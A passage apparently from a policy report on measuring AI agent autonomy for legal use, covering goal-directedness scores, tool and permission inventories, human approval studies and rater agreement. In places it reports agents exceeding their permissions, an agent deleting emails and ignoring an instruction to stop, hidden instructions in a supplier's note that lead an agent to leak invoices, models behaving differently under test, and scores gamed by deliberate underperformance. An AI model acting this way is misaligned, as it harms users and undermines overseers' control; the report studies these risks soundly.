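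Neither method is practical for most legal assessments. The assessor needs access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have and the software firm may not have if it rents the model. Each probe also works only on the model it was trained on, so a regulator would need a new one whenever a laboratory released a new model.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that better tests won't solve the problem. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot objectively measure the system itself. Their argument has four main premises, some stronger than others.

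They begin with goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. They say that in such cases the measure can't distinguish having a goal from having the capacity to reach it.

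That is correct, but it is a limit on particular tests. MEG gives a score of 0 whenever decisions can't affect the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness. A score of 0 therefore means that the test produced no evidence, and the assessor should run a different test in which decisions can affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a measure adjusted for ability could in theory handle the stone and the black hole. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the best possible result would equal the random result in both cases, so the score would be zero divided by zero. This is undefined, so the assessor would at least know that the test can't work.

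A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. Adding a condition makes any description more specific, and the same behaviour may fit every version. The refund agent's record could fit the goals "pay what the policy allows", "close complaints quickly" and "avoid a second email from the customer".

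An assessor can separate any two of these descriptions with a suitable test. For example, a complaint that the policy requires the agent to investigate for a week would distinguish following the policy from closing complaints quickly. But there is always another description that no one has tested. The premise therefore counts strongly against any claim to have found a system's one true goal. It counts less against a score for a goal that the law has defined in advance, because two assessors can then test the same thing. However, such a score won't reveal a goal that nobody thought to list, and undisclosed goals are one of the main reasons for wanting the measurement.

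When agents affect one another, as when two mice compete for cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so in practice assessors have to simplify it, for example by treating the other mouse as part of the environment. The score then depends on the simplification.

The refund agent does deal with customers who adapt, and some will learn which complaints get paid. Menon and colleagues' experiment also shows that one agent's record can change how another pursues its goal. But a calculation isn't subjective just because it is too large to complete. Testers can give every system the same scripted customers, as Arike and colleagues did with their emails, and get comparable results. These results hold only for customers who behave like the script, so customers' adaptation limits how far an assessor can generalise.

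The last premise is that probing a model's internals won't settle the matter, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that the type of classifier might be the reason. The experiment also used raw weights from many separate networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues decoded the activations of a single model while it worked. The result therefore casts doubt on a universal goal detector, but it doesn't rule out finding goal-related information in one particular model.

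Rajcic and Søgaard's premises support only the claim that goal-directedness can't be scored without first choosing a goal, a set of situations and a formula, which is narrower than the conclusion they draw. Once those choices are fixed, different assessors can in principle get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, but someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence there.

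### Readiness for legal use

A legislator who wanted to use one of these scores would first have to choose which goals to test. Everitt and colleagues tested tower building and Arike and colleagues tested investing, but there is no agreed set of goals for commercial agents. The choice could decide the outcome, because an agent tuned to settle complaints might keep trying to issue a refund through ten technical faults but give up on building a tower of blocks after it collapses once.

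There are also no norms for interpreting the scores. A psychologist can compare a person's test result with those of thousands of others, but Everitt and colleagues published scores for only eight models, the newest from early 2025. Nobody can say whether 0.67 is high for a product on sale today, so a threshold at that level might cover almost every agent or almost none.

The tasks are also too simple. Everitt and colleagues say that researchers would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before treating it as a robust property that predicts behaviour in other settings. Their own main tasks used at most five blocks. None of the studies shows that a model's score on a toy task predicts how it will behave when managing a shop's bank account.

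Even a reliable score that adjusts for ability could rank systems in the wrong order for a law about risk. Suppose an assessor tests two agents on 100 simulated websites with security flaws, and random actions break into none of them. The weaker agent can break into 5 and does, so it scores 1. The stronger agent can break into 80 but breaks into only 40, so it scores 0.5. A legal duty that applied to scores of 0.8 or more would cover the weaker agent and exempt the stronger one, which broke into eight times as many sites. Doing badly on the subtasks also raises a system's score for the same overall result, because it lowers the estimate of the system's ability. A provider might exploit this, and models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested.

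Replacing the score with plain task completion would not solve the problem, because a completion rate doesn't distinguish an agent that respects its limits from one that ignores them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within their permissions while completing tasks that required several tools. The Llama models completed roughly 27% to 63% of their tasks and overstepped their authority in fewer than 18% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90% but overstepped in about 43% to 61%, even though they could have finished the work without doing so. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that competence causes overstepping.

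It isn't clear whether a law should treat persistence as a risk or a safeguard. A shop's refund agent that drifts easily might start paying refunds because a customer sends enough angry emails. But Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction, and could pursue a harmful goal for longer. A regulator would want the refund agent to persist when a customer pushes and to stop when the shop tells it to, and a single persistence score can't measure both.

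Using a copy of the refund agent that can't pay anyone, an assessor could test in turn how it responds to a payment system failure, a series of angry emails, and an instruction to stop. From the records, the assessor could count how many times the agent retried and how many actions it took after the instruction, and check whether it looked for another way to pay. Two assessors who used the same faults, emails and version of the agent could compare their counts without having to agree on what the agent's goal was.

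## Directness of impact: tool and permission inventories as evidence

Directness of impact is how far an agent acts without a human in between. It seems to take less work to assess than how often the refund agent retries a failed payment, which an assessor has to run the agent to count. The scaffold's code normally lists the tools the agent uses to pay refunds and write to customers. The code or a settings file also contains the 200-euro limit and the rule that sends larger refunds to a clerk. Two assessors who open the same files will find the same limit, so directness of impact looks like the easiest of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to audit.

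Tools also come with documentation. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), they are often wrappers around a company's existing software interfaces, with a description of what each tool does and what input it takes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people use only this kind of description to separately classify 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for the type of action, such as reading, deleting or spending. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.89 for whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. Both figures exceed the 0.80 that Caban proposes for scores that determine legal compliance.

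But the three annotators never ran the tools or read their code. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether a tool's description fully covers its effects. If a tool named "search_orders" also deleted old orders, the annotators might all wrongly agree that it only reads data.

An assessor also has to distinguish limits that the software enforces from those that are only instructions to the model. A system prompt is a much weaker boundary than a set of tools, although Osmond and Jego describe an agent's purpose as strictly bound by both. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The clerk's approval should therefore count only if the scaffold blocks large payments without it.

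### Scoring an agent from its source code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, developed a way to score agents by reading their orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that passes text between models, tools and people. They measure "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and explicitly leave agenticness aside. Their measure is still close to directness of impact, because it combines what a system can do with how much humans control it. It has five attributes, of which the first two concern impact and the other three concern oversight:

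| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that protects the host computer | Can reach both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum |
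| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The method has been tried on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. For most attributes, the scorer looks up settings in the code. For example, the values of the "human_input_mode" setting, "always", "terminate" and "never", correspond to the three levels of human involvement. For actions, the agent gets the higher level unless the program switches off its ability to run code. Observability has no single setting, so the scorer searches for code that keeps logs or displays the agent's activity.

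Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen and then agreed on consensus scores. Eight applications reached the higher level for actions, and seven reached it for environment and for human involvement. The framework's default settings strongly influenced the results because most developers had kept them. Composio was an exception and consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protective container.

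Cihon and colleagues also measured agreement between raters and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 across all attributes. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. They attribute the low agreement on actions partly to developers who write their own tools or add a second framework, which the standard settings do not reveal.

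Part of the difference may come from the sample. The consensus put eight of the ten applications at the same level for actions. If the individual scorers used the levels in the same proportions as the consensus, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed in about 78% of comparisons. The consensus levels for orchestration were more varied, so the same calculation gives chance agreement of 0.38 and actual agreement of about 80%. The scorers may therefore have agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration. The trial included too few applications with limited tools to show whether scorers can reliably tell them apart from the rest.

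The scale for actions is also too coarse for many legal purposes. It puts the refund agent and an agent that can only search a catalogue at the same middle level because both have preset tools. Human involvement is hard to score when one application contains several agents. In two of the ten applications, one agent consulted a person while the agents that did the work ran without human input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

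Researchers have since automated some of this work. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a program that analyses an agent's source code without running it and lists the agent's components. Two of the researchers then checked the list against the code. But such a list should not be reduced to a tool count. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of 13 coding agents, found that raw tool counts were not comparable because the agents divided their functions differently. One agent might have a single tool for all file operations, while another has separate tools for opening, editing and deleting files.

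### An inventory for the refund agent

A more useful inventory records what each tool can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes permission systems that classify actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. With a limit and an approval step added, the refund agent's inventory could look like this:

| Action | Read or write | Can the shop undo it? | Cap | Human approval |
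|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read | Nothing to undo | None | None |
| Pay a refund of up to 200 euros | Write | Perhaps | 200 euros per payment | None |
| Pay a refund above 200 euros | Write | Perhaps | None | Clerk, before payment |
| Send a message to a customer | Write | No | None | None |

The payment tool has two rows because it works differently above and below the limit. An assessor could turn the inventory into a rating with a simple rule:

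1. Cross out every action that only reads data.
2. Cross out every action that cannot take effect until a person approves it.
3. If nothing is left, directness of impact is low. If the shop can undo everything that is left and all of it has a cap, directness is medium. Otherwise it is high.

Small refunds and apology messages remain after the first two steps. The shop can't take back a message once the customer has read it, and nothing limits how many the agent sends, so the agent gets the top rating, "high", regardless of how much it can refund.

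Many assessors would find that odd and might leave messages out as mere text. A message can have serious consequences, though, for example if it promises a replacement that the shop then has to deliver. The other entries also depend on judgement:

- **Undoing a refund.** The shop can ask for its money back, but the customer may refuse or may already have spent it.
- **The cap.** The limit applies to each payment and not to the total. A thousand mistaken refunds of 200 euros would cost 200,000 euros, and the agent could pay a 600-euro refund in three parts without involving the clerk.
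- **The clerk's approval.** If she approves everything without looking, large refunds should stay on the list at step 2.

The refund agent is rated medium only if the assessor leaves out messages, considers refunds reversible, accepts a cap per payment and trusts the clerk's approval. Two assessors who disagree about one of these can reach different ratings, even though they read the same files and copied the same limit into the table.

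A regulator could remove some of this disagreement with more specific rules. It could require a daily cap, count messages to customers as actions, and define "reversible" to mean that the shop can restore the earlier situation without anyone else's cooperation. The small refund would then be irreversible, and the agent would be rated high for two reasons.

### The tools that agents have

A regulator also needs to know which tools are common, since a category that includes almost every agent is of little use. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools to any agent that connects.

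Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools for AI agents from 19,388 servers that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads for the 3,854 servers that had download data. The share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

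Stein's figures show which tools developers installed, not how often agents called them. Installing a server counted as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who wanted only its search function also added to the figures for its action tools. The data also leave out tools that companies build for themselves, so the refund agent's payment tool would probably not appear in them.

Stein also had people check the model's labels. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model about perception, reasoning and action in 81% of cases, with a kappa of 0.7. Six experts did the same for a second distinction, between narrow tools and general-purpose ones such as a web browser. Agreement was lower, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3.

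Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer to measuring actual use. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software through the company's models, and used Claude, one of those models, to judge the context of each call. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions. One example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which supports the entry for messages in the refund agent's inventory.

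The figure for human involvement is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's labels and found that those reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but some reporting involvement were wrong. However, Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's employee reviews an action later, or whether a payment is only simulated. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls for one task, as coding agents do.

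The two studies together suggest that the distinction between read and write tools is too crude to define a legal category. Stein counts editing a file as an action, although a programmer can often restore the old version in seconds. A legal duty for every agent with a write tool could cover most agents in use. Limiting that duty to agents that take irreversible actions without approval might cover far fewer.

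### Granted and effective permissions

Even a careful inventory may list only an agent's granted permissions, the ones set in its configuration. Its effective permissions, meaning everything it can do in practice, can be much wider.

The gap between what an inventory lists and what an agent can do is largest for general-purpose tools. A browser is one row in the inventory, but an agent with a browser can do anything that a website lets a logged-in user do, from reading a news article to closing a bank account. The assessor therefore can't mark that row as reversible or irreversible. General-purpose servers made up 50% of downloads at the end of Stein's study, and 94% of their downloads involved the ability to act. The distinction on which Stein's experts agreed weakly is therefore the one that matters most here.

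Permission rules can be just as broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says many of these rules, such as one that allows any command starting with "python", in practice allow everything. An assessor would be wrong to record "Python only" as a restriction, because a Python program can delete files, send data or make a payment.

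Tools that are harmless by themselves can also have serious effects in combination. For example, an agent that can look up orders and send messages can send one customer's address to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of a company's invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The request involves an acceptable tool, recipient and file name, even though the file contains information the agent isn't allowed to send.

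An inventory lists tools one at a time, so it doesn't show the sequences in which an agent can use them. Three tools form six ordered pairs and thirty form 870, not counting longer chains. Hossain and colleagues instead use a monitor to track where data comes from while the agent works. If the agent writes a file after reading confidential records, the monitor treats the file as derived from those records. In a test, it detected 89.2% of 120 prohibited actions. But the monitor has to run alongside the agent, so it can't provide a rating before the product goes on sale.

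An agent may also inherit permissions from the person who starts it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning from MCP's documentation that a server on someone's own computer "runs with your user account permissions". Suppose the clerk installs the server for the refund agent's tools on her office computer. If her account can open the payroll folder, the server can open it too, even though the agent's configuration mentions only orders and refunds. An assessor therefore has to list each account's rights as well as the tools. The clerk's rights might change even if nobody edits the agent, for example when she moves to another department.

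Some tools appear only while the agent is running. An agent that uses MCP requests a current list of tools from each server, and the server's operator can add one at any time, so an inventory can quickly become incomplete. The provider can prevent this by allowing only named tools or by placing a filter between the agent and the server. Yan built a filter in which a language model classifies each new tool and then applies the user's rules. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop it, the filter matched the human annotators' complete set of action labels 69% of the time and their main label 90% of the time. A wrong label could let a dangerous tool through without a prompt. Some agents can also write new tools for themselves, and Stein expects monitoring published tools to stop being useful if this becomes normal.

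People can also carry out an agent's suggestions. Suppose the refund agent wrongly tells a customer to cut the cable of a working kettle before claiming a refund, and she does so. The agent's impact was indirect, because a human acted in between. A low score for directness would be correct under the definition but a poor guide to the risk. The same applies to a chatbot without tools whose medical or financial advice thousands of people follow.

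A list of granted permissions is better evidence of what an agent can do than of what it can't, because an agent may be able to exceed its permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, for example, reached computers outside their authorised scope.

### When human approval mediates an action

Relying on the inventory's approval column means assuming that the clerk can and will stop a bad refund. Software can ensure that she is able to by holding the payment until she clicks. Whether she examines the request depends on her, and the available evidence on human behaviour is discouraging.

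Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because they would approve the same share if 3% of the requests were bad and they caught every one. Users seem to pay more attention to the agent's plans, since they reject 39% of them. But plans are also more open to disagreement than single commands.

Anthropic therefore tested whether reviewers would reject requests it knew to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they have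 seen many times. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

The information on the screen makes a difference as well. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 actions each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

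| What the reviewer saw | Prohibited actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

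Reviewers with more information made better decisions but needed more time. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in favour of the reorganised screen to 3.8 points against it. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the prohibited actions. They knew that their task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were bad, so a clerk who sees one bad refund a week may be less alert than they were.

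The clerk who confirms two hundred recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The volunteers took about as long with the short description, and they approved more than half of the prohibited actions. Refund requests may be simpler than the tasks in the experiment, so 18 seconds doesn't prove that she isn't reading them, but it would be a good reason for an assessor to look more closely.

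Giving people more control over the rules may not help. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so an inventory of these agents would list most consequential actions as requiring human approval. Yet 148 of the group's 245 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant had approved them. The group blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points, than participants who had set no rules and approved or rejected each action.

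Approval settings can also understate supervision. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. The two kinds of supervision are still not equivalent for directness of impact, because a clerk who monitors the refund agent can stop the next payment but not the one it has already made.

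An assessor will often lack the records to tell which kind of supervision took place. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. A legal duty that depended on approval would also have to require a record of what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. Laws on automated decisions already raise the question of whether a reviewer's involvement is genuine, and a company might add an approval step mainly to escape a duty.

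The most direct test copies Anthropic's method of planting bad requests among real ones. The shop could give its clerk 50 false claims for large refunds over several weeks, with the payments disabled, and count how many she rejects. If she rejects 40, her detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The inventory would then list this rate instead of "Clerk, before payment", and a second assessor could check it by repeating the test. The legislator would still have to decide what detection rate is high enough to treat the clerk as a check between the agent and the customer's money.

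## Whether auditors using the same rubric agree

When a shop tests its clerk with false refund claims, a second assessor can repeat the test and compare the counts. A rubric requires more judgment, because the auditor has to decide which written level fits a whole system. In two studies, several people separately rated the same AI systems for autonomy, and their agreement depended heavily on what they had to judge. Neither study covered all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, so the evidence about agenticness as a whole is indirect.

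In a trial by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers scored ten applications using the applications' source code, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conducted a much larger survey.

### The CSET survey

Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reports on more than 360 people who made over 1,800 classifications. According to CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument*, each respondent read short descriptions of 5 out of 15 AI systems and chose a level for each. Half of them saw a rubric that explained the levels, and half did not. The survey compared four frameworks:

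| Framework | Levels of autonomy | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Eight, including sector and type of data |

Respondents were good at judging a system's impact but struggled in every framework to assign the right level of autonomy consistently. They did better on autonomy with the labels in framework C than with "high", "medium" and "low". They did significantly worse without a rubric. An online guide by Aiken and Dunn, also called *Classifying AI Systems*, adds that frameworks C and D more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate classifications compared with framework A without a rubric. That figure covers all dimensions, and its baseline lacked a rubric, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better labels for autonomy.

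Slides about the survey that the OECD (2022) published are more positive. They list autonomy among the dimensions that people classified more accurately or consistently, because a majority chose the right level for all but two systems. But a majority is a low standard for a legal test. If 60% of auditors choose the right level and the other 40% choose the same wrong one, two auditors picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

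Framework C probably helped because respondents could check specifically whether the system acts, decides or only perceives. But it makes fewer distinctions, so the refund agent and an agent that manages all of a company's purchasing would both be at the "action" level.

The survey is also limited evidence about auditors. CSET wanted to know how the public and policymakers could use the frameworks, and it ran the survey before companies began selling language-model agents. Everyone who rated a system read the same description, while real auditors may collect different evidence. "Accurate" can only mean that a respondent chose the level someone else considered right, and researchers can disagree about which level is right. Aiken classifies AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo, as highly autonomous because it makes its own moves, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo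 3 out of 5.

### One rater for six systems

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rates six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as social agency and goal formation. Each system gets an active score for the time when it is working on a user's task or talking to the user, and an ambient score for idle periods. These are the averages:

| System | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|
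| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves made all the ratings alone, and he developed the system that scores highest, a companion called Airi. He discloses this conflict of interest, calls the scores provisional and says inter-rater reliability is unknown.

A second rater could easily change the order of the systems. Each score is an average of seven ratings, so moving one rating by one level changes the score by 0.14. This is the entire difference between the active scores of Claude Code and Manus, and between those of ChatGPT and Siri.

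The rubric's wording leaves room for different scores. Claude Code's active score for environmental agency, which covers work that a user has started, is 4. But the test for level 4 requires a system to monitor its environment and act "without task prompts", so a rater who took the test literally could give Claude Code a 3.

Airi's ambient score depends on a more important question of interpretation, which is whether activity started by a timer can count as self-directed. A timer regularly starts Airi's software while the user is away. Presgraves rates the resulting activity as self-directed (level 4) rather than scheduled (level 2), arguing that the timer only provides computing time and that the content of the activity comes from Airi's internal state. He acknowledges that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected ambient ratings at 2. If that applied to all six dimensions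 on which Airi has a 4, its ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14.

### Panels and databases

Having more raters helps only if someone keeps their separate scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a panel at a global bank scored ten platforms for building agents. The panel watched live demonstrations and rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities, including planning and memory. The bank did not keep the individual scores, so Ali and colleagues could not calculate inter-rater reliability.

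The ranking matched the consensus in the panel's discussions, but Ali and colleagues point out that the same people produced both. Their formula also allows different raters for each platform, so a platform might have scored low partly because its raters were strict.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports how nine core contributors to a language model rated the agents that helped them build it. They considered the agents more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. An auditor who gave these agents a single score would have to decide which kind of work mattered most. The contributors directed the agents themselves, so their ratings could differ because they had different experiences with the agents as well as different standards.

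Both editions of the AI Agent Index relied on review by colleagues. Casper and colleagues say several authors reviewed the 2,200 or more entries on 67 systems, but they don't say how often the reviewers disagreed. They admit it was sometimes hard to tell whether a system met their criteria. Their decision procedure also let them include systems at their discretion, which they did only for products that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

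Staufer and colleagues report that, for the later edition, seven annotators each covered certain categories of information for all 30 agents, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries (2.7%) and resolved them through discussion.

This is useful quality control, but it doesn't show that independent auditors would agree 97% of the time. A reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may accept it even if she would have chosen a different one. Many entries also record simple facts, such as a release date. If each agent has one entry for its level of autonomy, only 30 of the 1,350 entries are about autonomy. The annotators could therefore have disagreed about the autonomy of every agent without exceeding 37 discrepancies in total.

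Staufer and colleagues also assigned many agents a range on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels of user involvement, such as levels 2 to 4 for ChatGPT Agent. A range is more accurate than a single level when a product works differently from task to task. But two auditors can easily agree on a range that covers three of the five levels, and a legislator would still not know which duties to attach to it.

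### OWASP's risk factors

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has developed a rubric that turns properties of agents into a single number. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) lists ten "risk amplification factors" to be scored with the rubric. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security company Spektion says it was still the current version in mid-2026.

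AIVSS builds on CVSS, the usual system for rating the severity of software flaws. According to Spektion, it combines the CVSS score of a known flaw with a score for agentic risk, a threat multiplier and a factor for protective measures. Any disagreement about the CVSS score therefore carries over into the AIVSS score. Two auditors could also reach the same AIVSS score while rating the individual factors differently, so a regulator would need to know how closely auditors agree on each factor.

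Even good agreement among CVSS assessors would be only partial evidence that auditors using an agenticness rubric would agree. A CVSS assessor rates one known flaw, while an agenticness auditor has to consider everything an agent might do. Autonomy levels for surgical robots are closer to what an agenticness rubric measures, but a surgical robot performs a limited set of procedures, usually with a surgeon in the room. Classification under the EU AI Act depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, so two lawyers could agree that the refund agent is not high-risk and still disagree about how agentic it is.

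### Different evidence

Auditors can disagree because they have seen different evidence. Presgraves observed Airi for about eleven months but rated the other five systems from documents and product behaviour. A rater with the same access to Claude Code might notice behaviour missing from the documents.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) came close to measuring this effect. Language models rated how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents, on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence. In the main assessment, 12 of the 30 agents got no rating because the models had not seen the necessary files.

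Engineering quality is a different property from agenticness, but an auditor of the refund agent could have the same problem. An auditor who never opens the settings file may not know that the software blocks refunds above 200 euros. A law would therefore have to specify both the rubric and the files, records and interviews an auditor must use.

Auditors who see the same evidence can still disagree if that evidence is poor. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of automatic emergency brakes in cars. They saw only an overhead replay that showed vehicles as boxes. All three gave the same rating in more than two thirds of cases. The researchers suggest that the lack of camera views and traffic context was one likely reason for the remaining disagreement. CSET's respondents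 similarly gave more varied answers when a description did not include a specific use.

### Vague levels

Auditors can also read the same complete record and disagree about what the categories mean. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had three annotators mark where someone should have intervened in an agent's work, and whether the agent should have paused, reflected or asked for clarification. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for where to intervene, barely better than chance. It was 0.23 for "reflect" and −0.11 for "clarify". One annotator never used "pause". On one stretch of work, one annotator chose "clarify", another chose "reflect", and the third chose both "pause" and "reflect".

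Timing an intervention is a different task from scoring autonomy, so these values don't predict how closely auditors would agree. They do show that a complete record can't make up for unclear categories.

Autonomy scales have unclear categories too. Staufer and colleagues set their minimum for autonomy at level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a system still relies on a human for critical decisions. They equate this with level 2 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where the user and the agent share the work. An auditor could reasonably match it to level 4 instead, because the user at that level signs off on consequential actions.

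### Halo effects and averages

Ali and colleagues looked for a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on different dimensions rise and fall together, and got 0.98. Eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score, and the ninth, ease of use, had a correlation of 0.66.

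Ali and colleagues argue that dimensions such as memory and support for technical standards should not vary together so closely across such different products. They think the simplest explanation is that the panel was scoring the overall quality of the demonstrations. A company with more money and better engineers might also do well on most dimensions, so the correlations don't prove a halo effect. But they do show that the nine scores contained much less information than nine independent scores would.

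A halo effect can increase agreement between raters. If a polished demonstration impresses the whole panel, everyone will give high scores for the same irrelevant reason, and an agreement coefficient can't be used to detect this. Ali and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence for each dimension, and either having raters score the dimensions in separate sessions or assigning each dimension to specialists.

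Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose one auditor gives the refund agent 4 for directness of impact and 1 for long-term planning, while another gives it 1 and 4. Both averages are 2.5, even though the auditors differ by three points on each score.

An average also treats the levels as evenly spaced, but a rubric usually establishes only their order. Suppose agent X is at level 2 on two properties, while agent Y is at level 1 on one and level 4 on the other. Y has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. But if level 4 is only slightly above level 2 and should count as 2.6, Y's average falls to 1.8, below X's. Presgraves acknowledges this problem and considers the separate ratings more meaningful than the averages. OWASP's document includes a similar caveat about its own formula.

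### Better questions, examples and training

Auditors agree more easily about facts than about overall judgements. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and had three language models classify the same papers independently. Caban and the models largely agreed on whether a paper reported any measure of agreement corrected for chance (alpha = 0.83), and 26 papers did not. They agreed less on whether each paper used a suitable measure and reported it fully. The share of papers with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, depending on the rater.

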